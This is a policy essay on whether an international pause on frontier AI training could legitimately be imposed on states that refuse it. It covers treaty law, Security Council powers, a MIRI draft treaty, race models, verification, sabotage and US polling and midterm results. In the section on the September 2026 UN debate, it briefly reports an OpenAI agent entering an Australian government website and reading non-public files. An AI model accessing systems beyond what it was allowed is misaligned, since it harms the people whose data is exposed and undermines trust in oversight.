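People who lose a national vote on a pause took part in the decision, whereas a foreign government that rejects the pause has lost no such vote. If forty governments sign a treaty to stop frontier training and a country with large data centres declines, the signatories have to justify imposing the pause by appealing to the danger, to obligations the refusing country already has, or to that country's own interests, because the two sides share no procedure for deciding the matter.

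### Why a treaty does not bind outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A third state takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. A pause treaty would therefore not bind a state that refused it, whether forty states had joined or all 192 others.

States can also acquire obligations through custom, which forms when they generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds even states that never signed anything, but a state can escape a rule if it objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile rule for measuring bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. Objecting does not exempt a state from the few rules that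 allow no exceptions, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. No custom of pausing frontier AI exists, because no state has yet paused it. If one began to form, a government could escape it simply by continuing to object.

Requiring consent protects weak states from rules that strong states write for their own benefit. In a democracy, it also gives voters a say in international law. The second reason does not apply to a dictator, whose refusal may reflect only his own wishes, and the first is less persuasive when the refusing state is a great power. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has long argued that state consent is a poor basis for the legitimacy of international law, partly because so many governments do not represent their people. But those who reject consent must still explain what would replace it, and the obvious candidate is the United Nations Security Council.

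### What the Security Council could order

Every member of the United Nations has agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council may order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to international peace. Its orders take priority over other treaties and bind even states that object.

For decades the Council used these powers mainly against particular countries, such as Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. Neither resolution has an end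 date. A resolution on AI could similarly require every state to criminalise training runs above a threshold and to control the trade in chips.

Critics complained that the Security Council was legislating when it adopted Resolution 1540. The Council was supposed to respond to particular crises, they argued, but here fifteen governments were making general rules for every state, indefinitely. Before the vote, India objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should make law about weapons of mass destruction, though it voted for the resolution. The complaint would be stronger against an AI pause, because several governments openly want to build more capable AI, whereas hardly any claim a right to arm terrorists.

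A further problem is that any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, which also needs nine of the fifteen votes to pass. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both permanent members, and so is Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. The Council could therefore order Brazil to stop training frontier models but could not order the United States to stop against its government's will. If the United States and China agreed on a pause, they could use the same rules to bind nearly everyone else, provided Russia, France and Britain did not veto it and enough elected members voted for it. That would be lawful, but a country that had to obey could still ask why the two governments whose companies caused most of the danger got to write the rules.

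### September 2026 at the United Nations

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution, that he would not stifle it, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had signed.

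UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral system of AI risk management with independent oversight. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that other countries pool money and computing power to build a state-of-the-art open-source model. A pause led by Washington and Beijing would probably forbid such a project. The state refusing the pause might then be France, a friendly democracy with a veto in the UN Security Council.

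The Security Council met on AI the next day, as it had in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman told the members that labs in San Francisco must not make the most important decisions alone, and that these decisions need "governments accountable to the people they serve" (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments (Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025, urged governments to agree on binding rules. He denied that the companies are trapped in a race, calling it "the product of choices" and "not a law of nature" (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against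 unilateral AI control*).

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, and that the Council should share good practices instead of creating a global regulatory scheme. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation but gave equal weight to development and security. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also reports that Australia's prime minister told journalists in New York that day that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. Australians have no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI.

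### The agreement that MIRI researchers propose

The most detailed plan for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

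They therefore want a coalition that the United States and China lead and that as many countries as possible join. Its Executive Council would at first have only those two members, who would have to agree on every new decision. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the inspections. The draft sets these limits on computing:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
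| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the computation the draft would allow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect small companies and university departments but hardly any individuals.

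At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so cheating with a hidden cluster of that size would be very slow. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same cluster could reach the same capability in about ten weeks. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make frontier AI more capable or the pause harder to verify. Inspectors would interview the researchers involved, whom Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands, and whistleblowers would report violations.

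Under the draft, countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Only members could own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised it. Members could pressure outsiders with sanctions and visa bans, and would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development outside the agreement. If pressure failed, they could disrupt the work by other means. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

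That presumption is reasonable between members, who have accepted it. But members would also treat a country that never signed the treaty as a threat to humanity if it trained a large model for weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues model parts of their text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built bombs, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them too. The world has survived these exceptions, but Scher and colleagues want a stronger rule because they think the world could not survive even one superintelligence.

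They concede that a coalition could abuse several parts of the plan, including centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. But they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

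This comparison is fair if the alternative is a superintelligence that a few people control. It is less reassuring if that system would never have been built, since the world would then have the monitoring without the benefit. The coalition's government also raises doubts, because one of its two council members is a one-party state and the rest of the world could be subject to rules on research and hardware without a vote on them. The halt might last decades, and since new decisions need agreement between Washington and Beijing, either government could presumably keep the limits in place for everyone.

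### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

The signatories would have a stronger complaint if refusing countries were already breaking the law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes that case. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that covers any threat to human existence, even while the science is uncertain. It combines this principle with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. It argues that existing laws do not fulfil this duty because even the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty do not specifically address extinction.

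The first step is open to dispute. International courts have often discussed precaution but have been reluctant to declare it binding on all states, and the United States has traditionally called it an approach, not a principle. The right to life has better support, but the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not bind China, which signed it in 1998 but never ratified it.

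A stronger legal basis is the older rule that states must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. An arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941 held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms across the border. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. No court has applied this reasoning to AI, but a claim could arise from an incident like the agent's entry into the Australian website.

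A duty to regulate does not necessarily require a pause. A government that required independent testing, emergency shutdown and secure data centres could argue that it was taking reasonable care. Its neighbours would need evidence that only stopping would be enough. Even then, the law of state responsibility would allow them only peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending trade obligations they owe to the offending state. The duty therefore helps to justify economic pressure on a reckless state, but not an attack on it.

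### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Coercion would be unnecessary if the states refusing a pause were better off joining it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would be true, using a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If one state wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and a W of 1 means that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, the resulting catastrophe makes both states lose C. The chance of this is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

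Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose that its rival pauses. Pausing as well is then at least as good for it when

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) / r − 1

Here q is the state's chance of losing if both choose the same policy, r is the 15 percent risk from racing, and B measures the speed the state gains by racing, which is 1.5 in the main example. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, q is 0.5 and the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, so a catastrophe must be at least that many times as bad as a safe victory is good.

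If C is 5, their formulas give each state these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state should race if it expects its rival to race, but pause if it expects its rival to pause, since pausing then has a payoff of 0.50 and racing only 0.08. Both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs assurance that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. If C exceeds about 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does, and if C is below 1.6, both will race.

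A pause is harder to secure between unequal rivals. Under the formula, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both choose the same policy should pause whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4. The follower should join only when C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is the most likely form of state dissent. Threats could change the follower's choice, but so could a credible promise from the leader to share the gains. If that promise lowered W from 1 to 0.5, the follower's threshold would drop to about 1.3.

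The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. A government that put the risk from racing at 1 percent, and still expected the same gain in speed, would pause when facing an equal rival only if C were at least 38. In the model itself, the threshold rises only to about 3.8, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a safer race is also a slower one. Nobody knows whether that is true of real AI development.

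Their "pause" is also temporary, and one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. Under a halt of several decades, there might be no prize for either state, and each government would have to compare racing with the status quo. A comfortable country might be happy with the status quo, but a poor or threatened one might not.

Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. Real governments choose repeatedly and may misjudge how far ahead they are. More than two may be able to race, which would probably make a stable pause harder. A president who faces an election within four years may prefer a quick success to the country's long-term interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

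Some writers conclude that a binding pause may be closer than critics think because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence includes the safety order that President Biden signed in 2023, which Trump has since revoked. The harm of human extinction would far outweigh the benefit of a technological victory, so governments that refuse a pause probably doubt the danger, as Trump does, rather than misunderstand their interests.

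### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Even governments that want a pause may refuse one that others can secretly break. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, by running a huge weapons programme after joining it.

AI chips are easier to find than germs because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, satellite images, power data and surprise inspections to find existing chips, then tracking new ones from the factory. Inspectors would also have to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. They would need physical access at first, because remote methods are immature.

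Algorithms are much harder to inspect. A few researchers could find a better training method with little equipment, and the discovery might fit on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers if they became powerful enough to matter. Barnett's argument that long-term enforcement leads towards a worldwide police state is strongest here.

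Verification does not have to be perfect, though. If C is 1 in the earlier example of two equal rivals, secretly racing during a joint pause is worth 0.57 to a state that goes undetected, while keeping the agreement is worth 0.50. If the other side notices early and starts racing too, the cheating state gets only about 0.28. A chance of detection of about one in four is therefore enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average. This assumes that the honest state notices in time to catch up, so inspectors have to find a violation months before the training finishes. That seems achievable for a large data centre during a pause of a year or two, but doubtful for a pause of thirty years, unless research actually stops.

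### From "globalist scheme" to "joint guardrails"

Trump negotiated with China despite his refusal at the UN. Within days, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

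Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody gave details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

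None of this limits what either country may train, but it resembles the opening stage of the MIRI plan, in which governments build confidence and share information before they accept limits. It also suggests that Trump objects more to UN oversight than to a deal between two leaders. Such a deal would be easier to reach but would leave everyone else with less say.

China also had reasons for suspicion in those weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries protested (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. After hearing this, China could reasonably wonder whether a pause would make it safer or merely keep it behind. In the model's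 terms, American policy was raising W while American diplomats were asking for trust. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Force and sabotage

Suppose the coalition has offered to share the benefits and imposed sanctions, and neither has worked. The refusing country's largest training run will finish in four months. Some members want to bomb the data centre, and others would rather corrupt the run with malicious software.

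The UN Charter forbids force against another state except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers think self-defence also covers an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test, from a dispute over an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time for deliberation. A training run with four months to go does not meet that test, and the country conducting it isn't planning to attack anybody.

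In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would produce material for weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme, so historians still argue over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Sabotage can be less bloody. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet software in 2010, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without killing anyone, which slowed Iran's programme but did not end it.

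In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers could threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance, and so deter them. This would require no treaty, but each power would have to know what the others were training and recognise a dangerous training run in time. A nuclear power might also mistake the sabotage of its data centres for the start of a war.

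Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a more demanding test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They ask whether an international body has the continuing consent of democratic states, respects the least controversial human rights, does more good than any feasible alternative, and follows its own rules and stated aims. The body must also release enough reliable information for outsiders to check these things and press for changes. Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as too weak a standard and global democracy as unachievable at present.

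The MIRI coalition could pass much of this test. Its benefit would be immense if the danger is real, and inspecting data centres violates nobody's basic rights. The coalition would fail on integrity if its leaders exempted their own military projects. Democratic consent would be doubtful if countries such as India and France joined only to avoid losing their chips. Openness is the hardest criterion to meet, because the evidence about a dangerous model may be unsafe to publish.

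An institution's legitimacy does not by itself give it the right to bomb a state. In an earlier article, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane would allow force against a danger that is not yet imminent only if those proposing it first present their evidence to the Security Council and later submit to an impartial investigation, with penalties if they were wrong. If a veto blocked the Council, a coalition of democracies could decide under similar rules. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators could search for the alleged weapons. After an attack on a training run, they could examine the developers' records and perhaps an unfinished model, but they could not observe what the finished model would have done. It would be hard to prove the attackers wrong, so the threat of penalties would restrain them much less than Buchanan and Keohane intended.

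The case for pressure weakens as the pressure becomes more violent. The coalition needs little justification for refusing to sell chips, since nobody has a right to buy them. Broad sanctions need more justification because they hurt people who had no part in the decision. Sabotaging a single training run might be defensible if independent experts had seen strong evidence that the system was dangerous, the coalition had made a fair offer, and nobody was likely to die. Bombing would be much harder to defend, and against a nuclear-armed state it would risk the kind of catastrophe the pause is supposed to prevent.

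### A world majority against one electorate

The refusing country may be a democracy whose voters rejected the pause by a clear margin. Supporters of the coalition will answer that most of humanity disagrees with those voters, and the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, seems to give that majority a claim.

No existing procedure can measure whether most of the world's people support a pause. The General Assembly gives Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same vote as India, so a majority of its members could represent less than a tenth of the world's population. Weighting votes by population would give China and India together more than a third of the total. By the V-Dem Institute's count, roughly seven in ten people live under autocratic governments. These governments cannot show that they speak for their citizens on AI or any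 other issue, so a democracy has reason to resist when they claim to outvote it.

The best argument outsiders have for imposing a pause on a state that refuses it is that the state's AI development puts them at risk. This argument does not depend on how many outsiders there are. One small neighbour with a well-founded fear of death could make it even if every other country were content. If the danger is imaginary, people have no right to close a harmless data centre, even if eight billion of them believe in the danger.

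Both sides then need someone neither controls to judge the danger. The UN's scientific panel could supply evidence, but no government has agreed to be bound by its findings. Other states could reasonably ask a democracy that refuses the pause to open its largest training runs to foreign inspectors, because inspection would burden it much less than a pause and would show whether its neighbours' fears are justified. If it refused even that, sanctions would be easier to defend. In return for accepting inspection, it could ask for a vote in the body that sets the limits, which the proposed council of two would not give it at first.

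## What publics and voters say they want

No country has held a national vote on pausing AI, so the referendum in which 58 percent of voters reject a pause is hypothetical. Polls, elections and local ballots are only indirect evidence of how a real one would go. In the United States, most people say they want AI development to slow down, but it is much less clear that they would accept the downsides of a law that forced companies to stop.

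### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters began asking about a slowdown after the open letter of 2023. That summer the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll asking American voters whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey about superhuman AI shortly before it published its statement against superintelligence. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that made voters choose between caution and staying ahead of China. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about speed again in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports their results, which came out on 8 October, after that summer's incidents.

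| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, summer 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
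| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 72 and 64 percent figures come from different questions, so the drop does not show that Americans have become less worried. Pew Research Center has asked the same question for years, which makes its results a better guide to the trend. In 2021, 37 percent of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose to 52 percent in 2023 and was still 50 percent in 2025. Much of the worry therefore dates from the arrival of ChatGPT, long before any attacks by AI agents.

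Even polls taken within weeks of each other disagree. In mid-September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below the AP-NORC figure. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but differences in sample and wording could also explain the gap.

For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, just after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share feared that people would use the models to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they expected medical breakthroughs.

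A pause on frontier training falls between slowing AI and stopping it completely, since models already in use could keep running. Two other polls come closer to the question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared on 10 September, two weeks before Sanders and Casar formally introduced their bills, so those voters can hardly have judged the final text. Voters who support a pause do not necessarily support the penalties in the House bill, which would allow a programmer to be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

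Americans also differ in why they worry about AI. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 percent a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, and only 33 percent a high risk of human extinction. These differences affect how long a majority for a pause would last. If a pause ends once scientists can control superintelligence, AI may by then threaten more jobs than before, and people who supported the pause to protect their jobs might feel cheated.

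### How wording and costs change the answer

People readily agree with statements when agreeing has no consequences for them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a 1974 experiment in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Interviewers presented one group of Americans with the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 60 percent agreed. They presented another group with the reverse statement, and 57 percent agreed.

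An older experiment is more relevant to a ban. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 54 percent of people with an opinion wanted the United States to forbid speeches against democracy. When he asked others whether it should allow such speeches, 75 percent said no. Forbidding speeches and not allowing them have the same practical effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The Future of Life Institute's respondents could choose to hold back superhuman AI until it was proven safe, which sounds gentler than forbidding companies to build it.

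Wording also affected the polls on the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support across several versions of the question. The research group Rethink Priorities used somewhat more neutral wording and found a bare majority of 51 percent in favour, with 25 percent against.

Mentioning China has less predictable effects. In the Fox poll, voters who had to choose between caution and beating China chose caution by four to one. In the CBS poll, most people wanted to slow down and also to develop AI faster than China, which is possible only if China slows down too. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. None of these pollsters asked whether the United States should stop training if China carries on.

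Polls also rarely ask whether people would give anything up. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans would keep rules on AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is a benefit to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast. A proper test would mention a consequence that respondents dislike, such as a later cure for cancer or a fall in the value of their pension.

The Swiss climate referendum of 2021 shows how a campaign over costs can reduce support for a law. In the spring, pollsters for the public broadcaster found 60 percent of voters in favour of the new law. Opponents then campaigned on the price of petrol and flights. Support fell to 54 percent in the next survey, and 48.4 percent voted for the law in June. If support for a pause also fell by roughly 12 points, a pause that started at 64 percent would still pass with 52 percent, but one that started at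 51 percent would fail with 39 percent.

People may also become less hostile to AI after learning about it. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to question experts and discuss chatbots. Afterwards, a larger share of participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact. Meta, which makes chatbots, commissioned the exercise, and nobody asked the participants about superintelligence. The result still gives supporters of a pause a reason not to assume that better-informed voters would agree with them.

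### Opinion outside the United States

The British may be at least as cautious as Americans. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 60 percent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent favoured a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. As in America, the milder measure was more popular.

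Opinion varies widely between countries. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that 50 percent of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 percent in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country's population, and people living under censorship may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

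People can also like AI products while fearing superintelligence, so the Chinese figure doesn't measure opposition to a pause. But it weakens the argument for overriding a Chinese refusal on the grounds that the refusal may reflect only a dictator's wishes, because many Chinese citizens might refuse as well.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The next morning St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, reported that they would hold at least 228 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats.

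In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Voters can call many issues a major factor in their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' main concerns. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but that voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The president's party also loses House seats in nearly every midterm election.

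The race for governor of Texas shows how hard it is to read a verdict on AI into these results. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on data centres, beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott. Abbott had called Texas the future centre of AI development a year earlier, but by election day he had also announced a stop to new permits, so Texans who liked data centres had no obvious candidate.

The political groups that spent the most on AI policy did not offer voters a pause either. Public First, which Amodei and others fund, wants stricter regulation, and Leading the Future, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backs, wants lighter rules. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many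 candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups mostly stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

One contest did centre on a politician known for regulating AI, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. A single primary is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that voters reliably reward politicians for restraining AI.

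Some Democrats nevertheless claim a mandate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Casar described the result as an early sign of a larger political upheaval over AI. They may be right about where opinion is going, but people who voted Democratic because of petrol prices were not endorsing a ban on superintelligence.

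### The local votes on data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer about data centres. News reports often state that about 33 of about 45 local ballot measures passed, a count taken from the tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, the count dates from the early hours of 4 November, when another six restrictive measures were on course to pass, one measure had failed, and five places had not reported.

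National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later counted 41 measures decided by voters in ten states, who favoured new limits in 40. Some tallies are higher because they cover a longer period. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's tally of at least 50 measures from the whole of 2026. Of the 47 decided by then, 46 had gone against the industry. The exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

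In some respects these votes are better evidence than polls, because apart from a few advisory questions they changed the law, and voters had something to lose. In Ohio, which had about half the measures, a business group puts past and planned investment in data centres at $40 billion through 2030. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that measures there still passed with up to 87 percent of the vote. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures nationwide.

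However, these votes were on data centres, not AI research. The most common limit, 25 megawatts, would still allow frontier training. That much power can run roughly 17,000 H100 chips with their cooling, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks. A town could adopt the limit and still host a training run that the House bill would forbid. If the town banned data centres altogether, a company could build elsewhere. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned.

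Many people who oppose local data centres give reasons other than distrust of AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed having a data centre in their community. According to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), their reasons included the environment (28 percent of answers), quality of life (15 percent), distrust of AI or its industry (13 percent) and utility bills (10 percent). Angela Huffman, an organiser of a successful ban in Ohio, says she does not oppose AI, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

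Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, therefore treats these votes as decisions about permits and costs. That is mostly right, but it separates local concerns from attitudes to AI too sharply. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Dislike of AI may have strengthened the campaigns even where people talked about water and noise. But a pause on training would not solve the neighbours' problem, because companies would keep using their data centres to run existing models, and the noise and electricity demand would continue.

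### Leicht's case against campaigning for a pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks people who fear a catastrophe should not try to turn this anger into a pause. He made his case in *Press Play To Continue*, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. He accepts the advocates' view of the danger for the sake of argument but objects to their political strategy.

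Leicht argues that a pause appeals mainly to the left of the Democratic Party and the populist right, whose ideas seldom win 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates gain by attacking such ideas, because doing so shows that they are not against growth. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the moratorium within hours, with terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht concludes that this radical demand does not help moderate allies, because no moderates want a weaker version of it.

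Leicht fears the success of a campaign for a pause even more than its failure. He argues that a coalition large enough to pass a pause would need people who care about jobs, electricity bills and the power of technology companies. These groups have stronger lobbies than people who fear extinction, so the safety provisions would be dropped first. He also expects that politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries and would pass a domestic pause without waiting for a treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence. Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, build up independent auditing, and restrict developers only where audits reveal a specific problem.

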